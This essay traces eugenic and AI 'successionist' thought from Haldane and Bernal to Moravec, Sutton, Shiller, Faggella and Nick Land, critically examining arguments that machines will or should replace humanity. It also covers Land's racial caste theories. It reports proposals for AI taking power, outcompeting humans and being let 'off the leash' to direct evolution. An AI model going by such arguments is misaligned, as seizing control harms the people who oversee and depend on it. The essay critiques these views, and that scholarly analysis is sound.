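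In 1951 Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for the idea of "humanity attempting to overcome its limitations and to arrive at fuller fruition". In a 1957 essay titled "Transhumanism", he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Bernal had expected a tenth of the population to change and leave the rest behind. Huxley wanted everyone to change and to remain human, so he gave transhumanism its name without proposing any successors to humanity.

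He remained a eugenicist and was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. At a symposium in London in 1962, he said that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its hereditary quality was falling, and called for new reproductive techniques to reverse the trend. This does not establish whether he influenced later transhumanists.

The shift from breeding to engineering was not steady. Bernal proposed engineering in 1929, but Muller and Huxley, who wrote later, still relied on heredity. The successors they imagined were also still human, unlike those of Bernal and Tsiolkovsky.

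| Writer | Who is deficient | What replaces them | Means | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane (1924) | People unfit to be chosen as parents | More gifted, better-behaved humans | Choosing parents and growing embryos outside the body | Live freely but leave no descendants |
| Tsiolkovsky (1925–35) | Imperfect and suffering creatures | Perfect, happy beings | Selective breeding and painless removal | Die out |
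| Bernal (1929) | Anyone with an ordinary body | Brains in machines, then joined minds | Surgery and engineering | Left behind, reduced in number or kept in a "zoo" |
| Muller (1935) | Almost everyone, compared with geniuses | People with the gifts of genius | Voluntary artificial insemination | Raise the chosen men's children |
| Julian Huxley (1936–62) | People with poor heredity, of any race | A humanity that fulfils its possibilities | Social reform, then eugenics | Live on, with fewer children |

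### The Geneticists' Manifesto

Haldane, Muller and Huxley signed the statement that became known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. It answered a question from an American news service, which had asked scientists how the world's population could most effectively be improved genetically. Muller drafted most of it around the time of the international genetics congress in Edinburgh in August 1939, and *Nature* printed it on 16 September, two weeks after Britain declared war on Germany.

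Most of the signatories' answer concerned politics. They said that nobody could compare people's inherited worth until everyone had roughly equal opportunities, and they rejected the doctrine that particular peoples have a monopoly on good or bad genes. They thought race prejudice would last as long as war and economic exploitation did, and therefore called for some kind of world federation. They also said that parents would need economic security and medical care, women would need help combining motherhood with work, and everyone would need access to effective birth control. Once these conditions were met, people could begin to choose voluntarily which heredity to pass on, with artificial insemination as one method.

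In *Anticipations*, Wells thought he already knew which populations would fail the test. The signatories of 1939 refused to predict this. That was the main difference between them and the racial eugenicists, and a large one, because it removed the excuse for acting against any existing population.

The signatories still believed that some heredity is better than other heredity and that humanity should deliberately have more of the better kind. They named health, intelligence and a temperament inclined to fellow feeling as the qualities to aim for, and hoped that within a fairly small number of generations everybody might regard what we now call genius as a birthright. Most parents would be glad of such a child, but the signatories didn't say how much of each quality is enough, or who should decide if parents disagreed. The voluntary principle settles this only while parents remain free to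 ignore the experts, and a eugenicist could easily think of conditions to attach to a poor family's relief, as Huxley had in a lecture three years earlier.

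## What do people who welcome replacement by AI argue today?

People who welcome replacement by AI expect engineers to build our successors, as Bernal did, and rarely talk about heredity. They argue that machines will take over no matter what anyone does, that machines could have more valuable lives than ours, or that machines are our children. Most rely on more than one of these claims, though each could be true without the others.

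### Inevitability

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his argument in *Mind Children* (1988) on the fact that people pass on culture as well as genes. They store culture in their brains, in libraries and increasingly in computers. It has changed ever faster since the invention of printing, but it has always needed human beings to look after it. Moravec expected this to end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Our DNA, he wrote, would then be "out of a job, having lost the evolutionary race", and the human race would have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Unlike Butler's machines, Moravec's would not need people to build or repair them.

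In a later book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and compared this contest to one between species. He wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". South America once had many marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When a land bridge joined it to North America, placental mammals came south and, in his telling, eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market robots would do the same to us. Their industries would compete for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond human reach, and people who could not afford necessities would be "squeezed out of existence". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was so disturbed by the passage that he reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't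 need us* (2000).

Moravec's example is weaker than it looks, because more than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and many palaeontologists think that most of South America's large pouched predators had died out before their northern rivals arrived. His conclusion also depends on a completely free market. He wrote that governments could tax the robots' industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. So by his own account, human extinction would depend on economic policy as well as on which species is superior.

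Moravec does not rank people against one another, since his robots outcompete all of us. But in a free market the poor would go hungry long before the rich, so the process would still sort people by wealth.

Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who compared AIs to children, gave a talk on AI succession in 2023 and summarised his reasoning in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable.

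Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries have sometimes held back a technology without a world government. Many ban the cloning of human babies, for example, and nobody is known to have cloned one in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. AI offers far more money and military power than cloning, so it will be harder to restrain, but disagreement among governments does not by itself make a technology unstoppable. The last step is doubtful because, although intelligence helps people gain power, the cleverest people do not run most countries. Sutton's claim is more plausible if the machines are vastly more intelligent than we are.

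Even a sound forecast would not show that succession is good, for the reason Moore gave about evolution. Sutton sometimes seems to move from predicting succession to approving of it. According to Slashdot, he asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter and is able to be. One answer is that it might use the power badly, and he told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who also thinks that humans will inevitably lose control once superintelligence arrives, but who doesn't welcome it. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he consoles himself that everybody dying would be worse.

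Sutton therefore needs separate reasons for welcoming succession, and he gave Patel several. He places AI at the end of a sequence that runs from dust to stars, planets and life. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and improve what they make. He thinks we should be proud to bring about this change. But engineers who train today's AI systems often cannot explain how those systems reach their answers, so the contrast is less sharp than he suggests.

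Sutton also thinks that most people have little to lose, because they have no say over atom bombs or nation states and the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He says humans should avoid the "entitlement" of thinking that the future must suit them because they were here first. But people with little say over their lives usually want more of it, and would gain nothing if everybody else lost their say too. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because a succession that nobody can prevent is not voluntary for those who object.

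None of this ranks some humans above others, though Sutton includes augmented humans among the possible heirs without saying who would be augmented. In *The future of AI*, an undated summary of a talk, he likens the politics of AI to the politics of people and wants decentralised cooperation in both, not central control based on fear. In a September 2025 speech, reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it. Some people also benefit from the absence of fear, and Sutton has since co-founded an AI company, Oak Lab, which he discusses in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

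### Greater value

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*) argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He presents replacement as a choice and does not claim that it is inevitable. He does not propose killing or forcing anyone, or barring anyone from having natural children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

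He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that they can be free of our faults, such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodies that age. He then argues that because resources are finite, the land and energy that keep humans alive could do more good by sustaining these creatures.

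Shiller gives no figures, but invented ones make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose the Earth can support 10 billion humans, whose lives score an average of 50 on a scale from 0 (no better than never existing) to 100. Suppose also that the same resources could instead support 40 billion artificial beings, each scoring 90.

| Use of the resources | Humans | Artificial beings | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
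| All for humans | 10 billion at 50 | None | 500 billion |
| All for artificial beings | None | 40 billion at 90 | 3,600 billion |
| One thousandth for humans | 10 million at 50 | 39.96 billion at 90 | 3,596.9 billion |
| All for artificial beings that feel nothing | None | 40 billion at 0 | 0 |

Replacing everyone makes total welfare about seven times larger. Most of the gain comes from efficiency, because the artificial population is four times the size of the human one. But someone who cares about average welfare instead of the total would also prefer replacement, since it raises the average from 50 to 90. Shiller deliberately does not choose between such theories.

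The argument fails if the machines feel nothing, as the last row shows. Shiller admits that he cannot defend the possibility of artificial consciousness in a short paper, and he calls it "a very reasonable stance" to say that we could never know whether we had succeeded. Acting on the total alone would also be dangerous. Anyone who simply multiplied welfare by probability would replace humanity even if the chance that the machines were conscious was only one in seven, since a seventh of 3,600 billion is still more than 500 billion. Shiller doesn't recommend this gamble, but his argument gives little guidance to people who are unsure whether the machines would be conscious.

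Humans have to make way only if resources are fixed. If artificial beings could live on energy from elsewhere in the solar system, both populations could grow. Even on a crowded Earth, the case for complete extinction is weak. In the third row, keeping 10 million humans reduces the total by less than a tenth of one per cent. Shiller accepts that we might keep a "token number" of people for the sake of diversity. This would be consistent with almost all of his argument except extinction itself, but the other 99.9 per cent of humanity would still have no descendants.

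The argument also depends on a principle that Shiller calls Future Beneficence. Under this principle, we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who those future beings are. The principle is controversial because nobody is worse off for never having been created, including the 40 billion artificial beings if we decline to make them.

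Shiller answers with the example of global warming. If we keep polluting, different people will meet and have different children, so the people who suffer from the warming will owe their existence to our pollution. Most of us still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit to ourselves. Shiller concludes that we must have reasons to care how well future generations live, whoever they turn out to be. He cannot find a convincing line between a duty not to make the future worse and a duty to make it better. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects far in the future, so we could never justify one unless the good effects counted too.

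This is a strong reply, but he does not consider the middle position that we might owe future generations decent lives without owing them the best possible ones. A ruined climate would leave many people below a decent standard, whereas humans who score 50 might well be above it. The middle position gives us no reason to improve lives that are already decent, but many people would probably accept that sooner than the end of humanity.

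Shiller also considers whether we might perfect humans instead. He argues that building a good design from scratch is easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be easy to fix, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space. The case for starting from scratch is stronger if engineers can choose a machine's traits one by one. But developers now train many AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing, from which the systems can pick up human prejudices. Shiller's second assumption, that we can easily leave our vices out, therefore looks less plausible than it did in 2017.

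Shiller ranks artificial beings above all humans, because every human ages and has faults. But his principle compares possible lives of any kind, so it could also rank humans against each other. It resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. If the lives of one group of humans scored 60 and those of another scored 40 in a world without AI, Shiller's reasoning would favour filling the next generation with children like the first group. He does not draw this conclusion, and he says that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people decide for themselves. In a footnote, he applies the reasoning to animals and says it is about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room. Tsiolkovsky wanted much the same for animals, for similar reasons.

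Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than Shiller to spread the idea of replacement. He calls the AI he hopes for a worthy successor. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes him describing it as "so capable and morally valuable" that we would gladly have it govern in our place. Faggella says that creating such an entity is ultimately the only moral aim of building artificial general intelligence. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he mocks the idea that all moral value will reside in "opposable thumbs" until the universe dies. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and thinks another carrier might take it further.

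If this is right, it is a good reason not to confine moral concern to our own species. But a particular machine might still not carry the flame, because Faggella's definition includes both capability and moral value, and a machine could have the first without the second. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists things that would make an AI more acceptable as a successor, among them consciousness, existing as separate individuals, and an interest in art and philosophy. Almost any AI might study physics because physics is useful, but it would not necessarily care about music. David Shapiro writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that he used to believe in replacement and still finds the arguments compelling. He says that Faggella now speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro can only interpret as something like the spark of life. Vaguer definitions make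 it harder to check whether a successor has the quality in question.

Faggella's torch stands for humanity as a whole, and in these statements he places no group of people above another. As far as has been reported, neither does Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015 and calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page expected a good outcome if we let digital minds be free, and accused Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. Because this account is Tegmark's recollection, it is better evidence of Page's general attitude than of his reasons.

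Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he considers it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", by which he means bodies like ours. This statement concerns all living things and does not rank some humans above others, whereas Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist, brought race into the argument. It also does not say that humans should disappear, since a person can be indifferent to what minds are made of and still want the existing ones to survive.

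Vox lists powerful admirers of e/acc, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Both men evidently like speed, but neither remark mentions replacing humanity, so the remarks show less than Vox suggests.

### Kinship

Moravec called intelligent machines "children of our minds" and thought we would want them to outdo us, as parents want their children to. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. The legal scholar John Danaher argues more modestly, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, that our lives may have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that these could include the lives of artificial beings. This is a reason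 to create artificial offspring, but not a reason for our biological children and grandchildren to disappear, since the two could live alongside each other.

Patel objected to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to hand power to a generation of them even though they were our descendants. He thought we should at least give AIs good values, as we try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel thought not, but said that parents teach honesty without having settled what morality is. Parents don't usually expect their child to replace everyone else's, though, and accepting that a child will become independent doesn't mean accepting that it may govern the neighbours or take their land.

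It is also unclear what these children would inherit. Moravec expected them to "share our goals and values", but Sutton said in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026 that he wanted an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from its own experience (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He has called systems trained on human text a dead end. If he succeeds, his machines will inherit much less from us than ChatGPT did, and will be our children mainly in the sense that we made them.

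Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who counts machines as part of humanity can claim to oppose human extinction and mean only the final kind. But Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, says that most people who want a posthuman future hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, rather than be replaced by separate machines. They would have a stronger claim than Sutton to kinship with their successors if an uploaded mind were the same person as the original. Torres thinks it would not be, because a computer could run two copies, and one person cannot be in France and China at once.

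The idea that machines are our children does not rank people by descent, because all humans would be their ancestors in the same loose sense. But a version in which particular people live on as machines could easily divide humanity, since only some would be able to make the change.

### The worthy successor meetings

Faggella brought supporters together twice in 2025. In June he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind" in a San Francisco mansion. Torres quotes Faggella's own claim that the guests included researchers from all the leading Western AI companies and most of the important philosophers of the subject.

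Vox's Sigal Samuel went to the second meeting, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. She agreed to name only the keynote speakers, but reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Samuel found a range of opinion among the guests, and attendance does not show that all of the AI companies' staff there, or their employers, favour succession.

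Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that even if no humans survived, the human spirit would live on, because AIs had learned from human text. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that people who build a technology they think might be disastrous feel a strong conflict, which draws them to ideas that make them heroes on the right side of history. This may explain why the belief spreads in AI companies, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, because people can also believe true things for comfort. The researcher's argument is poor anyway, because a library also preserves human writing, and few people would accept human extinction because libraries would survive.

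Another guest, a biologist, wanted humans to merge with AI. He said we should ask AI how best to do it, then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. Samuel paraphrases him as adding that only a select group of humans would reach the next stage. She does not report how he thought the group would be selected, but guesses sarcastically that it would be people privileged enough to drink cocktails at such events.

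The biologist divides humanity into those who have a future and those who do not, as Bernal did in his 1929 forecast. Moravec, Sutton, Faggella, Page and Verdon do not make this division in the statements above. The biologist may have been making a forecast too, and one guest's conversation over drinks is weak evidence of what the other guests believed. But according to Samuel, the biologist was very excited about the merger, and he seems to have found it acceptable that it would leave people behind.

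## How did Nick Land join racial selection to machine succession?

Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, has argued both that machines will replace humanity and that an elite is evolving away from everyone else. The biologist at the New York meeting combined similar ideas over drinks, but Land had published them years earlier and had given the second a racial form. In the early 1990s he claimed that capitalism was an artificial intelligence building itself out of human beings, all of whom it would eventually discard. About twenty years later, by then a writer on the far right, he added that people of high income and intelligence were becoming a new species.

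### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Land taught at the University of Warwick until the late 1990s. He and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, whose members mixed philosophy with computing, science fiction and rave music. His essays from those years, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, rely on the idea of positive feedback, which comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat works by negative feedback, turning the heating off when the room gets warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Engineers usually treat this runaway growth as a fault that ends when something breaks. In "Circuitries", Land argues that runaway growth can also be long-range, where the system redesigns itself as it grows and so need not burn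 out.

Land thought capitalism was a self-reinforcing system, in which profit buys machinery, which brings in more profit, which buys better machinery. In "Machinic Desire" (1993) he denies that greed explains the process. A financier who struggles to double ten billion dollars can have little personal use for the money, and Land compares such cravings to an addiction that serves the growth of capital. He expected human ownership to become a formality as software took over trading and production. He concludes that what we call the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to assemble itself from "its enemy's resources", meaning humanity's.

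Land took part of this from Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* he quotes. Moravec had borrowed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things on Earth to reproduce were clay crystals. On this theory, molecules such as DNA began as components of the crystals, grew less dependent on them and finally replaced them. Moravec thought that machines were now doing the same to us, and Land called this "post-carbon replicator usurpation". Moravec allowed that governments might tax the robots to support people, but Land thought it naive even to ask whether we want capitalism, since it already shapes what we want.

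The following year, Land gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a conference at Warwick. In it, he described markets learning "to manufacture intelligence" while politicians try and fail to keep control. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) quotes the talk's most famous line: "Nothing human makes it out of the near future."

Land seems to mean the phrase "from the future" fairly seriously, since he writes that future outcomes guide the process that leads to them. Readers can consider the rest of his argument without accepting this, because competition can reward companies for replacing workers with machines whether or not anyone wants a world without people. Andrew Critch's forecast of a machine economy relies on much the same incentives. Land's claim that nobody can separate the market from the economy it runs is less convincing, since governments have banned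 trade in slaves and, in most countries, in human kidneys, and their economies carried on.

In these essays the machines will replace everyone, so Land does not rank some people above others. His politics then were closer to the revolutionary left. *On Nick Land* (Wark, 2017) describes his earliest work as an attack on nationalism and "global apartheid". In "Circuitries", Land uses "neo-eugenicist" as an insult for the psychiatric system, which he accused of policing people with schizophrenia. *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* (Rios, 2025) notes that Land now tends to distance himself from these writings and has called them the work of "another life".

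### *The Dark Enlightenment*

Land had a breakdown, left academia and moved to Shanghai in the early 2000s. He then discovered the blog of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted to replace democratic states with ones run like companies. Yarvin's followers became known as neoreactionaries. Land gave the movement a philosophy and another name in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), a long essay he published online in parts.

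Most of the essay is an attack on democracy. Land argues that politicians win elections by promising voters other people's money, so democratic states gradually consume the wealth that science and business create. He considers China the most likely source of a new wave of modernisation. Yarvin called the universities and the press "the Cathedral" because he thought they enforced a belief in human equality as churches once enforced doctrine. Land accuses them of suppressing research into inherited differences. He sides with advocates of "human biodiversity" (HBD), their term for the belief that human populations differ genetically in intelligence and behaviour. Steel's *Just be Reasonable* quotes him as saying that HBD "is simply a fact".

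Land nevertheless thinks that white nationalism defeats itself. He relies on a blogger called hbdchick, who argued that the Church's long ban on cousin marriage made north-western Europeans less loyal to their kin and better at cooperating with strangers. Land thinks this is why they built modern companies and institutions. He argues that white nationalists would therefore have to revive the tribal loyalty whose absence had made Europeans successful, and would lose to less tribal rivals. He concludes that "racial Übermenschen make no real sense". He also thinks "generations of dysgenic pressure" may have left poor white Southerners at the lower end of the white range of IQ.

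This argument opposes white nationalism but rests on a racial theory. It assumes that marriage customs altered Europeans' inherited temperament and that this change explains their wealth and power. It gives much less attention to coal, conquest or the slave trade, any of which might explain much of that wealth and power without genetic change.

In the last part of the essay, Land turns to what he calls the bionic horizon, the point at which "a population becomes indistinguishable from its technology". He reasons that scientists can usually change what they understand, so once they can read the human genome they will also be able to edit it, and there will be no fixed human nature left to argue about. His example is the Oankali, an alien species invented by the American novelist Octavia Butler that trades genes with other species and rebuilds itself in the process.

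For scientific authority, Land relies on John H. Campbell, an American biologist who published the essay "The Moral Imperative of Our Future Evolution" in 1995. In the long passage that Land reproduces, Campbell argues that established species hardly change. New forms come from tiny groups at the edge of a species, where isolation, inbreeding and harsh conditions can quickly reorganise their genes. Most of these groups die out, but occasionally one finds a way to live and becomes a new species. Campbell infers that "tiny minorities of individuals do most of the evolving". He adds that evolution itself has advanced from chemistry to genes to nervous systems, and now to minds that can choose its direction. He calls the creature that will direct its own evolution *Homo autocatalyticus*.

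Land calls Campbell an "abyss" for racial nationalists who want their grandchildren to look like them, and advises them to "think face tentacles". He says eugenics does not distract Campbell, but immediately afterwards quotes a summary that uses the phrase "Campbell's eugenics". According to this summary, most people would never accept a programme to improve their heredity, so elite groups should abandon *Homo sapiens* as a "living fossil" and write new genes for themselves. Within ten generations, these groups would be as far above us as we are above the apes.

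Campbell's plan is eugenics by any ordinary definition, because it would influence heredity. But early twentieth-century eugenics programmes aimed to improve the whole population, whereas Campbell's elite would leave everyone else alone and become a separate species, much as the scientists would in Bernal's 1929 forecast.

Campbell's own biology conflicts with some of the uses his readers make of it. He says higher animals "are not the least bit fitter than their ancestors", or than microbes, only better at evolving. He also says nearly all breakaway groups die out. If his analogy holds, most elites that broke away would die out too, along with any children they had engineered.

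### "Hyper-Racism" step by step

In "Hyper-Racism", a short 2014 blog post, Land describes how the separation might happen without a laboratory. People tend to marry others of similar income and education, which geneticists call assortative mating. Land thinks that status depends heavily on IQ, so people who marry within their class also tend to marry someone of similar IQ. Because he takes IQ to be largely inherited, he expects the children of successful couples to be cleverer than average and to marry one another in turn. After enough generations, the classes would differ in their genes as well as their wealth, and eventually they would become separate species, dividing humanity "on an axis whose inferior pole is refuse". He expects the rich to get genetic engineering first, which would speed up the separation.

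Most of this was already in *The Dark Enlightenment*, where Land cited the American political scientist Charles Murray for the idea that assortative mating was turning class differences into "genetic castes". In the post, Land adds the claim that the castes will become species. He contrasts this future with what ordinary racists want, which is to keep existing races apart, and with what he assumes anti-racists want, which is for them to merge.

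Land's view differs from white nationalism because he values people for what they can do rather than for their ancestry. On his account, a Nigerian surgeon who marries a Korean banker joins the elite, while an unemployed white miner does not. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's article on Land quotes him insisting that the populist and partly anti-capitalist alt-right is "a very different beast to NRx", meaning neoreaction.

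But the theory remains racial, because Land also believes that some races inherit more of the relevant ability than others. Someone who holds both beliefs will expect the new species to include few people from the races he ranks low, even if the test itself is neutral. In *Anticipations*, Wells had also combined a neutral rule with a confident prediction about who would fail it.

It is harder to say whether the theory is eugenic. In the post Land mostly predicts what private choices will produce, which is different from running a breeding programme. In this respect he resembles the textbook social Darwinist, who leaves selection to competition. However, he welcomes the trend and, like the eugenicists, ranks people by heredity, using the word "refuse" for those at the bottom. He sees less need for the eugenicists' coercion because he thinks the market will achieve the result.

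### Testing the genetics

Some of Land's premises are sound, but what he infers from them is flawed. Spouses resemble each other in education and, less strongly, in test scores, and genes account for part of the variation in both.

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that is associated with genetic differences within one population under its existing conditions. It doesn't explain why two populations differ on average. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with the example of a farmer who sows one handful of genetically varied corn in uniformly good soil and another handful from the same sack in uniformly poor soil. Height is completely heritable within each plot, because all the differences there come from the seeds, but the average difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil. Racial gaps in income or test scores could likewise come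 entirely from the environment, even if both traits were highly heritable among white people and among black people. Genes could still contribute to differences between groups, but showing that they do requires evidence other than heritability within each group.

The claim about new species has a separate problem, because assortative mating widens the range of a trait without splitting a population in two. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and eugenicist, worked out the effect in 1918. In the simplest version of his model, assortative mating multiplies the genetic variance by 1/(1 − *rh*²), where *r* is the correlation between spouses and *h*² is the heritability once the effect has settled. If *r* is 0.4 and *h*² is 0.5, the genetic variance rises by a quarter over some generations and then stops. The population would have more people at both extremes but no gap between them.

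For a genetic gap to open, the elite would have to have children only with each other for a very long time. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans lived apart for about half a million years, and the two still had children together when they met. Even a few marriages between castes in each generation would keep mixing their genes.

Land's own account of how the elite forms makes its genetic isolation unlikely, because that account requires the elite to stay open to talent. He needs an efficient meritocracy so that status tracks ability, but in such a system the gifted children of poor parents rise and the dull children of rich parents fall, so genes constantly pass between the classes. If the rich blocked this movement, they could protect their dull children too, and the elite would soon owe its position to inherited wealth.

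Genetic engineering could avoid some of these problems. Engineers might someday give a small group changes, such as rearranged chromosomes, that made its members infertile with everyone else. This is physically possible and would not take half a million years. But the split would then result from a decision to divide the species, which governments could forbid, rather than from whom people marry. It would also be little evidence that the new species was superior, because scientists know far more about how to break genes than about how to engineer better minds. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly.

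### Selection as judge

The philosopher Reza Negarestani has a more basic objection. His influential essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014) argued that being human means continually revising ourselves by giving and testing reasons. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he accuses Land of turning Darwinian selection from an explanation into a justification, so that "whatever survives is taken to deserve survival". Land treats critics' objections as symptoms of human fear and doesn't answer them, which Negarestani calls a "get-out-of-reply-free card".

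Thomas Huxley made a similar complaint in 1893, but Negarestani adds the Russian revolutionary Alexander Bogdanov's point that what selection favours depends on the environment, and people can rebuild much of theirs. A market without taxes or labour laws selects for different things from one with them, yet Land treats one rather brutal arrangement as if it were reality itself.

The text is openly polemical, and Land has a reply. In "Machinic Desire" he writes that "all transcendent criteria are obfuscations", meaning that no standard outside the process can be used to judge it. On this view he never claims that the winners deserve to win, because "deserve" has no meaning here. The reply may work for the essays of the 1990s, but it undermines the later ones. If there are no outside standards, nobody is "refuse", democracy is not a degeneration, and a clever elite is merely different from the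 people it leaves behind. Land could answer that he only reports how society already awards status. That would explain why the elite calls itself superior, but it would give nobody else a reason to agree.

### Does race still matter at the end?

Two scholars of Land disagree about how important race is to him. Vincent Lê, an Australian philosopher, thinks it is a side issue. In a 2018 paper that Collegium Wikia excerpts, he says that arguments over human differences overlook the rise of an entirely new, artificially intelligent species. He thinks Land values capitalism because it will make every human being obsolete, white people included. Lê quotes the end of *The Dark Enlightenment*, where Land dismisses the products of "the dialectics of racial terror" as "trivialities" when seen from the bionic horizon. In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the magazine Aeon, Lê argues that Land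 has always wanted to cure people of the belief that the universe revolves around them, first through revolution and then through machines.

Jordan Carroll, in *Speculative Whiteness* (2024), a study of how the far right uses science fiction, thinks that race runs throughout Land's story. He starts from "Revenge of the Nerds", a blog post in which Land divides humanity into nerds and the masses. In Land's account, the nerds no longer need the masses, whose work they are automating, and they dream of leaving for floating cities or the Moon. Land expects space colonisation to act as a eugenic filter that only the most able will pass. Carroll points out that Land describes the masses as apes who cannot wait for a reward, an old racist stereotype. Land's elite includes successful East Asians, but Carroll finds him consistently hostile to black people, and concludes that his nerds are "engaging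 in white flight" when they leave the planet.

Carroll connects this with *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), in which the scientists Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argued that farming had bred patience and thrift into some peoples and not others. They called the disease-resistant Europeans who colonised the Americas "invaders from the future". Land had used almost the same phrase about machines sixteen years earlier, so he can't have taken it from them. But he does cite Cochran on space, and in both accounts whoever displaces the existing inhabitants is more advanced.

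These readings have weaknesses. Lê reads the bionic horizon as a new species of AI, but the passage is about genetic engineering and doesn't mention thinking machines. The "dialectics of racial terror" also seem to be quarrels about racism, and Land can find those trivial while firmly believing in racial differences. Carroll applies the joke about face tentacles to colonists in space, but in *The Dark Enlightenment* the joke is about Campbell's engineered elite. "White flight" is also an odd name for an exodus that includes Chinese engineers and is led by a man who expects China to overtake the West.

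The readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different stages. Land can think that no race will matter once machines have taken over and still rely on race to predict which people will go furthest before then. Lê is probably right about where Land thinks history ends. But Land's theory sorts people by inherited worth, and he calls some of them refuse. That harms them before machines take over, even if the elite would become obsolete too.

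### Who cites Land, and who agrees with him

Marc Andreessen is Land's best-known admirer in the technology industry. The Spectator notes that Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint", and The New Yorker reports that he has called Land his "favorite philosopher". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" but uses it to mean almost the opposite. He writes that the machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and that the Earth could support 50 billion people, whereas Land expects the machine to use humans and then dispense with them. Nothing in the manifesto endorses a theory of race. But Land's views on race had been public for a decade when Andreessen chose to honour him, which suggests at least that they did not put him off.

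The founders of effective accelerationism are closer to what Land wrote in 1994. Guillaume Verdon and a colleague who posts as Bayeslord wrote in their 2022 statement of principles that the process they wanted to speed up leads to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of "Meltdown". Like Land, they are indifferent to whether minds are biological, but they argue from physics and do not sort people into castes. Lê treats them as a separate movement that misunderstood Land, and says the same of the neo-Nazis who call themselves accelerationists, such as the gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, hoping to provoke a race war.

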